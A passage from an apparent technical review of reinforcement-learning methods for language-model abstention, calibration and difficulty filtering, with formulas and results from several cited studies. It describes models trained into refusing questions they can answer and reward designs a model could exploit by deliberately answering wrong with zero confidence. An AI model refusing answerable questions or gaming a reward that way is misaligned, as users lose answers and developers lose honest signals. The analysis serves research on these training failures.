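A three-way reward can also lead a model to abstain on questions it can answer. Suppose a wrong answer loses 4.5 points and the model is right 90% of the time on easy questions and 20% on hard ones. Answering an easy question then earns 0.45 points on average, and answering a hard one loses 3.4. The best policy is to answer only the easy questions. But if the updates from hard questions make the model more likely to abstain on every question, the larger losses on hard questions can outweigh the gains on easy ones, and the model starts to refuse easy questions too.

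One might expect the easy questions to pull the model back later, or the KL penalty to stop the drift. Che and colleagues show why both can fail. Let $\sigma(v)$ be the probability that the model answers, where $v$ is a score inside the model, and let $v_0$ be the starting value of that score. The effects of the reward and of the KL penalty on $v$ are

$$\sigma(v)\,(1-\sigma(v))\,\bigl[q-\lambda(1-q)\bigr] \qquad\text{and}\qquad -\beta\,\sigma(v)\,(1-\sigma(v))\,(v-v_0).$$

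Both contain the factor $\sigma(v)(1-\sigma(v))$, which approaches zero as the model stops answering. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from a negative number toward 0, so the training curve looks like steady improvement.

The proof assumes that answering every question would lose points on average, that abstaining is a separate choice made before answering, and that the model's choices on different questions depend on one shared, bounded signal. If each question had its own parameter, the model would come close to Chow's rule instead. An ordinary language model does not meet all the proof's conditions, so Che and colleagues also tested full models.

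They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard factual questions, chosen so that answering everything would lose points. The model's first token had to indicate either answer or refuse, which made the probability of answering easy to measure. On 500 easy questions held out from training, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten steps in all three runs. When the researchers forced the model to answer these questions, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had not lost the knowledge.

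A control set the advantages from the hard questions to zero and changed nothing else. The median stayed at 1.000 throughout, so updates on hard questions had caused the refusals on easy ones.

A single run with Qwen2.5-7B also collapsed within ten steps and stayed collapsed for about 6,000 steps. It recovered between steps 6,300 and 7,900, when the median probability of answering returned to 1.0, although the average reached only 0.65. Few developers would continue a run that long after its model had stopped answering.

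All these full-model runs used RLOO, which only mean-centres the rewards, so the collapse can happen without dividing by the standard deviation. In theory the division speeds up the collapse, with the average loss shrinking in proportion to $1/t^2$ instead of $1/t$ after $t$ steps while answers are still fairly common. Che and colleagues propose training the model to answer every question and report its confidence, then withholding uncertain answers afterwards. They also show that discarding unanimous groups and sampling new ones does not prevent the collapse.

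TruthRL did not collapse in this way, and Che and colleagues offer several reasons. It uses a penalty of 1, for which Chow's threshold is already 1/2, so there is no larger penalty for standardizing to cancel. Its training questions may also have been easy enough, especially with retrieved documents, that answering all of them would not lose points. They also argue that if answering did lose points, a rising average reward would not be evidence against a collapse.

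The test results only partly support the argument about difficulty. With documents, the untrained Llama got 48.8% of CRAG questions right and 43.5% wrong, a small net gain. Without documents, Qwen got 30.6% right and 48.1% wrong. Answering every question would probably have lost points in that setting, yet after training Qwen still answered about a third of the CRAG questions, most of them correctly. The two experiments also differ in how a model abstains, since TruthRL's models could abstain in their own words at any point in a response.

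### A race between improving and giving up

A model's accuracy also changes during training, so answering can become worthwhile after it has started to lose points. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied this in a general form. One option always pays $b$. The other is an attempt that pays $r$ if it succeeds, which happens with probability $p$, and nothing if it fails. If $k$ of the $n$ responses in a group take the sure option, their average advantages with mean-centring are

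$$A_{\text{sure}} = \frac{n-k}{n}\,(b - pr), \qquad A_{\text{attempt}} = \frac{k}{n}\,(pr - b).$$

Any group with both kinds of response therefore favours attempts if $pr/b$ is above 1 and the sure option if it is below 1.

Adding $\lambda$ to every score in the three-way reward puts the reward in this form without changing the advantages. Abstaining then scores $\lambda$, a correct answer scores $1+\lambda$ and a wrong one scores 0. The condition $pr/b > 1$ becomes $p > \lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which is Chow's rule applied to the model's average accuracy instead of its chance of answering a single question correctly.

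Bottman and Oblomkov tested this prediction on GSM8K with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, using groups of eight and mean-centred advantages. Before training, 70.1% of the model's answers were correct, so the break-even penalty was $0.701/0.299$, or 2.34. The model abstained on 2% of held-out problems.

| Penalty | Accuracy needed for answering to pay | $pr/b$ before training | Runs | Abstained after 100 steps |
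|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 37% | 1.90 | 2 | 1% and 3% |
| 1.88 | 65% | 1.07 | 1 | 3% |
| 2.93 | 75% | 0.94 | 1 | 6% |
| 9.38 | 90% | 0.78 | 2 | 99% or more |

With a penalty of 2.93, the model should have ended up abstaining if its accuracy had stayed at 70.1%. But its accuracy on the problems it answered rose above the required 75% within 40 steps, while it was still answering most of them. With a penalty of 9.38, accuracy reached only 80% in one run and 77% in the other, well short of the required 90%, and by step 80 the training samples contained no answers. Accuracy also rose to 79% with the lowest penalty, where the model hardly ever abstained, so the gains probably didn't come only from skipping hard problems.

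The models did not apply Chow's rule to each problem. With the two lowest penalties, they still answered most of the problems on which their chance of success was too low to justify answering. With the highest penalty, they abstained even on problems that the untrained model had solved in all eight attempts. Only the run at 2.93 was somewhat selective, abstaining on 11% of the problems that the model had solved at most five times out of eight and on 1% of the others. A penalty applied to a mixed training set can thus have more effect on whether the model abstains in general than on which problems it abstains on.

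A control on a separate logic task gives better evidence that improvement decides the outcome. The sure option was to claim, without proof, that a statement follows from given rules, and the attempt was a checkable refutation. Bottman and Oblomkov compared the real checker with a lottery that rewarded attempts at random, with probability equal to the model's initial success rate. Attempts initially received the same average reward under both, but only the checker's average rose as the model improved. In nine matched pairs of runs that started below the threshold, the model kept making honest attempts in five of the checker runs and two were undecided, while all nine lottery runs collapsed onto the sure option.

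They also found that training first with a large reward for successful attempts and then reducing it could keep a model honest at a reward level where training from scratch failed. This suggests starting with a small penalty when training abstention and raising it as accuracy improves, but they did not test such a schedule for "I don't know".

Bottman and Oblomkov calculated how dividing by the standard deviation would change the threshold in the logic task. With standardized advantages, the threshold depends on the group size, how often the model takes the sure option and how much success rates vary between problems. For a model with an average success rate of 77%, the threshold is a $pr/b$ between 0.97 and 1.00 with mean-centring alone, and 0.77 with the division. At 0.77, a success earns the same reward as the sure option.

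The shift comes from problems on which every attempt in the group succeeds. Just above that point, the rewards for attempting and abstaining in such a group are nearly equal, but dividing by the standard deviation makes the push toward attempting as strong as if the difference were large. The same thing happens with a three-way reward, because the reward for a correct answer is always 1 higher than the reward for abstaining, however large the penalty is. This is also why the threshold in groups of eight stays near 0.71 when it should be 0.82.

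With a large penalty, then, the division should make a model more willing to answer, but it can also speed up a collapse that is already under way. Bottman and Oblomkov did not train with the division, so which effect is stronger in practice is unknown. Repeating the GSM8K runs with standardized advantages would test this directly.

### Changing what an abstention earns

TruthRL's reward led to far more abstention when Gao and colleagues trained on Natural Questions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct abstained on 53.6% of the test questions, and its correct answers fell from 38.7% to 34.9%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 83.0%, and its correct answers fell from 23.0% to 11.9%. The TruthRL models trained on CRAG had abstained on only 25% and 52% of Natural Questions when answering without retrieved documents. The penalty was 1 in both cases, so the difference must come from the training questions or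 other settings.

Gao and colleagues call this an "abstention trap". Early in training, the most common groups that affected abstention contained wrong answers and abstentions but no correct answers, and abstaining always has a positive advantage in such groups. They describe the trap as irreversible, although both models in their final comparison still answered some questions.

Dividing by the standard deviation probably makes the trap harder to escape. It multiplies the advantage of one abstention among seven wrong answers by 3.02, but only by 1.44 if one of the seven answers is correct. It therefore gives the most weight to groups with no evidence that the model can answer. No run omitted the division, so this effect is untested.

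Several methods change the reward or advantage an abstention receives. KARL, by Gao and colleagues, makes the reward for abstaining depend on whether any response in the group is correct. TIAR, by Pan and colleagues, corrects the advantage after standardizing. *UCPO* (2026) calculates the advantages of answers and abstentions separately. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) uses labels that mark which training problems have an answer. The table shows how the standardized advantage of a single abstention in a group of eight depends on the other seven responses.

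| Method | Seven wrong | One correct, six wrong | Six correct, one wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong reward | 0 | −0.38 | −1.73 |
| TruthRL | +2.65 | +0.90 | −0.90 |
| KARL | +2.65 | −0.38 | −1.73 |
| TIAR | +3.65 | +1.61 | −1.61 |
| UCPO | group discarded | depends on the correct answer's advantage | depends on the correct answers' advantage |
| Abstain-R1, problem has an answer | −2.65 | −2.00 | −2.33 |
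| Abstain-R1, problem has no answer | +2.65 | does not occur | does not occur |

If a group contains a correct answer, KARL gives +1 to correct answers and −1 to everything else, including abstentions. If it contains none, abstentions get +1 and wrong answers get −1. Each group therefore has at most two different rewards, which avoids the distortion that standardizing can cause in the spacing between three. KARL matches TruthRL when no answer is correct and matches the right-or-wrong reward when at least one is.

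As a result, in groups of eight, KARL encourages a rare abstention only if the model's chance of being right is below about 22%, compared with 50% for TruthRL. Larger groups lower KARL's threshold further because they are more likely to include a lucky correct answer.

KARL also trains in two stages. The first applies the right-or-wrong reward to some questions, so the model can improve its answers without pressure to abstain on everything it fails. It applies KARL's reward to the rest, so the model doesn't stop abstaining altogether. The second stage applies KARL's reward to all questions. The table compares KARL with TruthRL's reward on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained only on Natural Questions.

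| Test set | Correct, TruthRL's reward | Correct, KARL | Wrong, TruthRL's reward | Wrong, KARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 34.9% | 42.7% | 11.5% | 16.7% |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 61.4% | 67.9% | 6.3% | 8.6% |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 39.0% | 57.7% | 4.0% | 9.5% |
| ARC-Challenge (science, multiple choice) | 71.9% | 80.0% | 10.0% | 10.9% |

KARL gave more correct answers on all four sets and also more wrong ones. Most of the gain in correct answers could come from answering more often. On BioASQ, for example, the share of questions KARL answered rose by 24 percentage points, with correct answers up 19 points and wrong ones up 5.5.

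**TIAR**, by Pan and colleagues, is designed to reward abstention more on hard questions than on easy ones. Its target reward for an abstention is $1-2\hat p$, where $\hat p$ is the share of the group's attempted answers that are correct. Including this in the reward before standardizing would also change the group's average and standard deviation. In a group with one correct answer, six wrong ones and one abstention, the correct answer's advantage would fall from +2.33 to +1.90. This would weaken the reward for correct answers on hard questions, where they are rare and valuable. In the authors' test, this version lowered average accuracy by 0.76 points. TIAR therefore keeps TruthRL's reward and adds $1-2\hat p$ to the abstention's advantage after standardizing.

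However, the correction never changes the direction of the update. TruthRL already gives abstentions a positive advantage when wrong answers outnumber correct ones and a negative advantage in the opposite case, and $1-2\hat p$ always has the same sign as that advantage. TIAR only strengthens the existing update, including in the groups that Gao and colleagues blame for the trap.

The measured benefit is small. On AbstentionBench, TIAR had a better abstention score than the same training without the correction on 17 of 31 datasets, and average accuracy was almost identical (72.6% and 72.7%). Each result comes from one run of 20 steps on 656 questions. Training with 0.3 times the correction did much worse than training with either no correction or the full correction, which suggests that chance differences between runs are large.

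*UCPO* compares correct and wrong answers only with one another, so adding or removing abstentions does not change how they compare. It derives the advantage of an abstention from that of the correct answers. But the method discards any group that doesn't contain both a correct and a wrong answer. Because an impossible problem has no correct answers, it again gives no signal, even when the group contains both wrong answers and abstentions. The model can therefore learn to abstain on it only through spillover from other problems.

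Zhang and colleagues compared TruthRL and UCPO with a method that needs no further training. They sampled the starting model's answers repeatedly, measured how much their meaning varied, and withheld the least consistent ones until the model answered the same share of questions as the trained model. Across nine combinations of model and question set, 26.9% of TruthRL's answers were wrong, compared with 31.3% for this method. UCPO did worse than the method, with 32.0% of its answers wrong compared with 24.6%.

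TruthRL's lead came from giving better answers, not from choosing better when to abstain. The starting model would have wrongly answered 84.3% of the questions TruthRL abstained on and 84.6% of those the simple alternative abstained on.

Abstain-R1 (Liang and colleagues) uses training data that records which problems have an answer, so it can distinguish an impossible problem from one that is too hard for the model. The other methods cannot, because they rely on the model's own attempts. If a problem has an answer, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention −1. If it has none, an abstention earns 0.3, or 1 if the model also correctly explains what is missing, and any other response earns 0.

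Standardizing scores within a group can erase the difference between the 0.3 reward for abstaining without a useful explanation and the full point for abstaining with a correct one. If seven responses to an unanswerable problem invent an answer and one abstains without a useful explanation, the abstention gets +2.65, the same as if it had earned the full point. The incentive to explain appears only when the group contains a correct explanation. If half the group abstains with a correct explanation and half abstains without one, each unexplained abstention gets −1.

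On solvable problems that the model cannot yet solve, this reward has the opposite effect to TruthRL's. When every attempt fails, an abstention gets −2.65 and each wrong answer gets +0.38, so training reinforces wrong answers. This keeps the model attempting such problems, but it also teaches it to guess rather than abstain.

Liang and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 4,600 examples that included abstentions with explanations, so that it would produce abstentions for the reward to reinforce. They then trained it with GRPO on a mixture in which about 30% of the problems had no answer. The resulting model handled unanswerable questions much better than the original and about as well as the far larger DeepSeek-R1, and it still did well on answerable ones. Because it received both the fine-tuning and the new reward, comparing it with the original model does not show how much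 each contributed.

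## Stated confidence and overconfidence

Instead of abstaining, a model can answer every question and state how likely each answer is to be right. A developer can choose later which answers to withhold, and a user can tell a 60% guess from a near certainty, provided the stated numbers are accurate.

Controlled experiments confirm that dividing by the standard deviation pushes a model's forecasts of uncertain events toward 0% or 100%. On problems with fixed answers, models can become overconfident even without the division.

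### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, often ten of them, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\,\bigr|.$$

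Here $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total number of answers. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and 100 with 60% confidence, and 60 are correct in each set. The gap is 0.3 in the first bin and 0 in the second, so the calibration error is 0.15.

A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

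The same measures work for forecasts, with "the event happened" in place of "the answer was correct".

### Scores that favour honest forecasts

An event either happens or doesn't, so a training program usually has no true probability to compare a forecast with. A proper scoring rule instead scores the forecast against what happened, and the average score is best when the forecast equals the true probability.

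The log-likelihood is one such rule. A forecast $c$ scores $\ln c$ if the event happens and $\ln(1-c)$ if it doesn't. If the true probability is $p$, the average score is $p\ln c + (1-p)\ln(1-c)$, which is highest at $c = p$. Another is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0), where lower is better. Its average is $(c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$, which is lowest at $c = p$.

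Many reasonable-looking scores are not proper. Suppose a forecast of probability $c$ scored $c$ points if the event happened and $1-c$ if it didn't. For an event with a 70% chance, an honest forecast would average 0.58 points and a forecast of 100% would average 0.70, so exaggerating would raise the expected score. The log-likelihood prevents this by penalizing confident misses heavily.

### Two forecasts in one group

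Standardizing can remove that protection. For example, a group might contain two forecasts, 0.7 and 0.99, for an event with a probability of 0.7, with the log-likelihood as the reward.

| | Event happens (70%) | Event does not happen (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for 0.70 | −0.36 | −1.20 | −0.61 |
| Reward for 0.99 | −0.01 | −4.61 | −1.39 |
| Mean-centred advantage of 0.99 | +0.17 | −1.70 | −0.39 |
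| Standardized advantage of 0.99 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.40 |

Both forecasts are scored on the same outcome. The 0.99 forecast scores 0.35 higher than the other if the event happens and 3.40 lower if it doesn't, a gap almost ten times as large. Mean-centring preserves both gaps and, on average, discourages the exaggerated forecast.

Dividing by the standard deviation turns both margins into the same gap, from −1 to +1. The result then depends only on which stated confidence gets the higher reward more often, and 0.99 does so 70% of the time. Training therefore favours 0.99 even though its average reward is much lower.

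In a group of two, any forecast above 0.7 would get the same expected advantage of +0.4 against the honest forecast. Using the Brier score instead of the log-likelihood would not change this. The abstention threshold shifts for the same reason.

### Why larger groups don't solve the problem

A larger group preserves some of the spacing between forecasts, but its standard deviation still depends on the outcome. Bereket and Leskovec approximate the average standardized advantage of a forecast $c$ as

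$$\frac{p\,\bigl(r(c,1)-\mu_1\bigr)}{\sigma_1} + \frac{(1-p)\,\bigl(r(c,0)-\mu_0\bigr)}{\sigma_0}.$$

Here $r(c,1)$ is the reward if the event happens and $r(c,0)$ is the reward if it doesn't. The symbols $\mu$ and $\sigma$ stand for the mean and standard deviation of these rewards over the model's own forecasts. The division has the same effect as replacing the true probability $p$ with a different target:

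$$\tilde p = \frac{p/\sigma_1}{p/\sigma_1 + (1-p)/\sigma_0}.$$

If the model's forecasts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two standard deviations are equal and the target is correct. Now suppose the forecasts cluster around a value $c$. The log-likelihood has a slope of $1/c$ if the event happens and $-1/(1-c)$ if it doesn't, so $\sigma_0/\sigma_1$ is about $c/(1-c)$, and

$$\frac{\tilde p}{1-\tilde p} \approx \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

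For an event with a probability of 0.7, forecasts clustered around 0.7 produce a target of 0.84. When the forecasts reach 0.84, the target rises to 0.93, and when they reach 0.93, it rises to 0.97. The target keeps moving toward 1 for any event with a probability above one half, and toward 0 for any event with a probability below one half.

Switching from one smooth proper scoring rule to another doesn't help. They all lead to the same formula, because a rule can only be proper if the two slopes balance at the true probability. The formula assumes that groups are large and that forecasts are tightly clustered, but not so tightly that the tiny constant in the denominator matters.

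Bereket and Leskovec found this pattern in simulated groups of 1,000 forecasts, with both the log-likelihood and the Brier score. The more overconfident the forecasts already were, the more the standardized formula overestimated the advantage of extreme forecasts. With mean-centring alone, the average advantage was correct apart from the harmless factor $(G-1)/G$.

### Experiments on uncertain events

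Bereket and Leskovec then trained models with standard GRPO, GRPO without division by the group's standard deviation, RLOO and PPO. Of these methods, only standard GRPO includes that division.

The synthetic task had 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories. Each category had its own probability of "yes", drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The model was only a table of parameters that selected one of 99 forecasts, from 0.01 to 0.99, for each category.

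The other task used real data from an experiment in which the gene-editing tool CRISPR turned down individual genes in human cells. Qwen3-4B had to estimate the chance that turning down a given gene would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity. Half the examples were positive, and the test genes were not in the training data.

| Method | Calibration error, synthetic | Calibration error, CRISPR | Accuracy, CRISPR | AUROC, CRISPR |
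|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 68% | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% | 0.72 |

By the end of training on the synthetic task, the GRPO-trained model forecast 0.99 for every category with a true probability above one half and 0.01 for every category below it. The true probabilities in those two groups average about 0.75 and 0.25, so this rounding alone gives an error of about 0.24. The CRISPR result is nearly as extreme. A model with 67% accuracy that always answered 1% or 99% would have an error of 0.32.

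Accuracy hardly changed because it depends only on whether a forecast is above or below 50%, which rounding doesn't alter. A developer who tracked accuracy alone would miss the problem. AUROC fell slightly because a model that rounds its forecasts can no longer rank a 60% event below a 90% one.

The controls rule out several other explanations. GRPO without the division still uses groups and mean-centring, so neither causes the overconfidence. The synthetic results barely changed when the researchers varied the number of updates per batch and made the clipping much stricter, so clipping doesn't cause it either. In the CRISPR runs, a small KL penalty did not prevent it.

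The CRISPR comparison probably exaggerates the harm a careful developer would see. Bereket and Leskovec chose the checkpoint with the best validation reward for the other three methods. They evaluated GRPO at the same late step to see where it ends up, although its validation reward had started to fall early in training. Stopping it earlier would have given better forecasts.

### Events with more than two outcomes

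Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, extend the theory to events with any number of outcomes. If outcome $k$ has a true probability of $q_k$, and $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of the model's scores when that outcome occurs, then in large groups the division changes the target to

$$\tilde q_k \;\propto\; \frac{q_k}{\sigma_k + \varepsilon}.$$

The target is correct only if all the standard deviations are equal. When they differ, it can be either too sharp or too flat. Suppose three outcomes have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If the standard deviation of the scores is twice as large when the least likely outcome occurs, the target becomes 56%, 33% and 11%, which is too sharp. If it is twice as large when the most likely outcome occurs, the target becomes 33%, 40% and 27%, which is too flat and ranks the wrong outcome first.

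Even with two outcomes, the target can be too close to 0.5 for a while. If an event has a probability of 0.7 but the model's forecasts cluster around 0.3, the earlier formula gives a target of 0.5. The forecasts still move in the right direction, but they continue past 0.7.

Ye and colleagues tested the division on GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters. They trained it, using groups of 16, to search a news archive and forecast events from Polymarket, a prediction market. One pair of training runs used the Brier score as the reward, and another used the log-likelihood. The table shows results on 230 later events, each forecast on several dates. This version of the Brier score adds up the errors for all outcomes, so it ranges from 0 to 2.

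| Training reward | Divided by standard deviation | Brier score (lower is better) | Log-likelihood (higher is better) | Invalid forecasts, out of 3,188 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | Yes | 0.763 | −2.005 | 121 |
| Brier | No | 0.673 | −1.515 | 3 |
| Log-likelihood | Yes | 0.779 | −2.127 | 10 |
| Log-likelihood | No | 0.687 | −1.542 | 13 |

The untrained model's Brier score was 0.731, and giving every option the same probability scores 0.771. Training with the log-likelihood reward and the division left the model's forecasts worse than before and no better than equal probabilities.

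For the pair trained on the Brier score, part of the gap comes from invalid forecasts, each of which counts as a 2. Leaving those out reduces the gap from 0.090 to about 0.04. Ye and colleagues also compared the models only on forecasts that were valid for both, and the division still did significant harm. It did not significantly change how often the model's top choice was right.

In these runs the distortion did appear as overconfidence, with higher stated probabilities for the top choice. The experiment extends the CRISPR result to a much larger model, larger groups and a task that includes searching for evidence.

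Some forecasting projects had already stopped dividing by the group's standard deviation. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports a calibration error of 0.054 for a model trained with a modified GRPO, close to the 0.043 for Polymarket's prices.

### Fixed answers and no stated confidence

In ordinary training on mathematics, the model doesn't give a forecast that can be scored, so the two-forecast example doesn't apply and researchers have to measure confidence another way. One option is the average log-probability of the tokens in an answer, which is higher when the text was more predictable to the model.

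Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, applied this measure to Qwen2.5-Math models. They took pairs of answers to the same problem, one right and one wrong, and checked how often the right one had the higher confidence. As GRPO training raised accuracy, that happened less often. Their version of GRPO left out the division and the KL penalty, so this kind of miscalibration can arise without either.

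Their explanation is that the advantage doesn't depend on confidence, so a wrong answer gets the same advantage whether the model was nearly certain of it or produced it by chance. They prove that training on such advantages does not guarantee a better ranking of answers by confidence. Their abstract calls the conflict inevitable, but the proof doesn't show that the ranking must get worse. To explain the actual decline, they suggest that training on easy samples makes the model more confident in both right and wrong answers.

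Their alternative gives more weight to pairs in which the model is more confident in the wrong answer. This improved the ranking by up to 15% in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and accuracy was at least comparable to GRPO's.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) also reports rising confidence. After GRPO training, Qwen3-8B's average confidence on the 2024 AIME rose from 0.88 to above 0.98, and the part of its calibration error that comes from overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. This compares the model before and after training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the division.

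The right-or-wrong reward cannot by itself explain the rise in confidence, because a policy gets the same reward whether it puts all its probability on one correct response or spreads it over several correct ones. Ma and colleagues blame this reward for the rise, arguing that the best policy under it puts all its probability on a single correct response.

### Rewarding a confidence report

A more direct remedy is to make the model state its confidence and reward it for being accurate. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version RLCR. If $z$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, an answer with stated confidence $c$ earns

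$$R = z - (c - z)^2.$$

At 90% confidence, a correct answer gets a reward of 0.99 and a wrong one gets −0.81. If the model states its true chance $p$ of being right, its average reward is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$, which increases as the model is right more often.

Both terms are necessary. With the squared error alone, the model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. If the log-likelihood replaces the squared error, the model can again benefit from doing this, even with the correctness term. A deliberately wrong answer then earns 0, which is more than the expected reward for an honest attempt with less than about a 65% chance of success.

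This reward also gives a signal on impossible problems. When every answer in a group is wrong, each earns $-c^2$, so training favours the answers with lower stated confidence. The model can learn from such a group even if it never abstains.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the training questions. The table shows results on ordinary HotpotQA questions, plus the average calibration error on six other datasets.

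| Model | Correct | Calibration error | AUROC | Calibration error, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| The same, with a separate model that estimates confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

The model trained with the right-or-wrong reward was wrong 37% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37, about what it would get by stating almost 100% confidence on every question. Its calibration error was lower than the untrained model's only because it answered more questions correctly. On the other datasets, where accuracy hardly changed, its calibration got worse. Damani and colleagues left the division out of their training, so it cannot explain this overconfidence. The right-or-wrong reward never scored the stated confidence, and nothing else in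 training kept that confidence accurate.

RLCR made the model much better calibrated with almost no loss of accuracy. On mathematics, calibration error fell from 0.26 with the right-or-wrong reward to 0.10 with RLCR, while accuracy went from 72.9% to 72.7%. The improvement came mostly from the reward. Asking the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence reduced its HotpotQA calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

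### Confidence rewards and the division

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes GRPO with division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards as the typical way to train on confidence rewards. Whether this division causes overconfidence should depend on how much the answers in a group differ.

Suppose a model has a 70% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt. In a group of eight answers, it states 70% confidence in seven and 99% in one. Under RLCR's reward, the overconfident answer earns 0.41 on average and each of the others earns 0.49. Yet the overconfident answer's standardized advantage averages +0.12, mainly because of groups in which all eight answers are correct. In those groups, its reward is only 0.09 higher than the others', but its advantage is +2.65. In very large groups, which almost always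 contain both right and wrong answers, its average advantage is negative, as it should be, at −0.13.

Larger groups don't help if the model gives the same answer every time, as it might on a factual question. All its answers are then right or wrong together, like forecasts of one event. If such answers are right on 70% of similar questions, the two-forecast example applies fully.

*EmoCaliber* (2025) describes a possible case of this. Its model names the emotion an image conveys and states its confidence. When the model was trained with a calibration reward and standard GRPO, most of its stated confidences ended up above 0.9. Removing the division and switching to a log-likelihood reward fixed the problem, but the researchers report only the combined effect of the two changes, so we can't tell which one mattered. Running RLCR on the same questions with and without the division would show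 how large the effect is for fixed answers.

### Limits of confidence training

In experiments by Ma and colleagues, RLCR's accuracy on mathematics was 4.3% lower than that of their own method, DCPO, which matched ordinary GRPO. DCPO rewards only the reasoning tokens for correctness and only the confidence tokens for calibration. Its calibration target is based partly on the share of correct answers in the group, which is less noisy than a single right or wrong result. DCPO reduced calibration error from 0.435 in the untrained model to 0.128.

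RLCR's formula suggests one reason for such a drawback. A model whose stated confidence matches its pass rate $p$ earns an average reward of $p^2$, so a small gain in pass rate raises its average reward $2p$ times as much as it would under a right-or-wrong reward. That factor is 1.9 at a pass rate of 95% but only 0.1 at 5%, so the reward gives little incentive to improve on hard problems once the model has learned to report low confidence on them.

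Che and colleagues make the same point and recommend giving correctness more weight than calibration. Their experiments used a weight of 2 for correctness, which changes the factor to $1 + 2p$, or 1.1 at a pass rate of 5%.

A model can also have a low calibration error without distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that stated confidences cluster at the same few values for right and wrong answers, even after training with RLCR or DCPO. RLCR's AUROC of 0.69 on HotpotQA is consistent with this.

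Che and colleagues also tested whether training on confidence avoids the collapse into abstention. They again used RLOO and the mixture of questions that had made Qwen2.5-1.5B stop answering. In three runs, the share of easy questions on which the model's confidence was high enough to answer rose from 47% to between 78% and 81%. Accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the Brier score improved from 0.27 to 0.22. Stating 50% confidence every time would score 0.25, so this last improvement is modest. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model did much better, with 98% of easy questions answered and a Brier score of 0.05.

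However, Che and colleagues read the confidence in these runs from the model's internal activity, using a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to predict whether the answer would be correct. They did not test the confidence a model states in writing. They cite work by Kumaran and colleagues, which found that stated confidence reflects how committed the model is to an answer more than whether the answer is correct.

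## Filtering training problems by difficulty

Rewards for abstention or accurate confidence can teach a model something from problems it always fails, but only if those problems are in the training data. Many developers filter them out before training, based on how often a model solves each problem, or discard a problem's group of attempts during training if all of them succeed or all of them fail, and sample other problems instead.

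### Removing problems before training

To filter problems in advance, a developer has a model attempt each one several times, counts the correct answers, and keeps the problems whose success rate falls within a chosen range. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a range of 20% to 80% as common and lists Skywork-OR1, Phi-4 and INTELLECT-2 among the models whose developers used some form of this filter.

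The filters differ most in how they treat problems the model never solves. The Allen Institute for AI kept them when it trained the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in *Olmo 3* (2025), and removed only easy problems. Mistral removed both the easiest and the hardest problems in *Magistral* (2025), and *INTELLECT-2* (2025) did the same. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) uses a milder filter that removes only problems the model solved in every attempt or in none.

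| Training data | Attempts per problem | Problems kept |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think, 7B | 8 | Solved 0 to 5 times |
| Olmo 3 RL-Zero, mathematics | 8 | Solved 0 to 7 times |
| INTELLECT-2, filtering experiment | 8 | Solved 1 to 4 times |
| Magistral, mathematics | 16 | Solved at least once, but not too often |
| *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* | 16 | Solved 1 to 15 times |

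Mistral's filter reduced 501,000 mathematics problems to 38,000, a cut of 92%. Mistral used two passes because the first model was too weak to judge the hardest problems, and it expected a single pass to discard many difficult problems as unsolvable. In the first pass, Mistral Large 2 attempted every problem 16 times, and Mistral trained a 24-billion-parameter model on the problems of suitable difficulty. This stronger model then attempted the whole original set, and its results determined the final selection.

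A model that has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all 16 attempts 44% of the time. A success rate measured before training also goes out of date as the model improves, as *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) points out. Later in training, Zhu and Han's model succeeded at least once on about a quarter of the problems it had previously failed in all 64 attempts. A filter would have removed these problems at the start.

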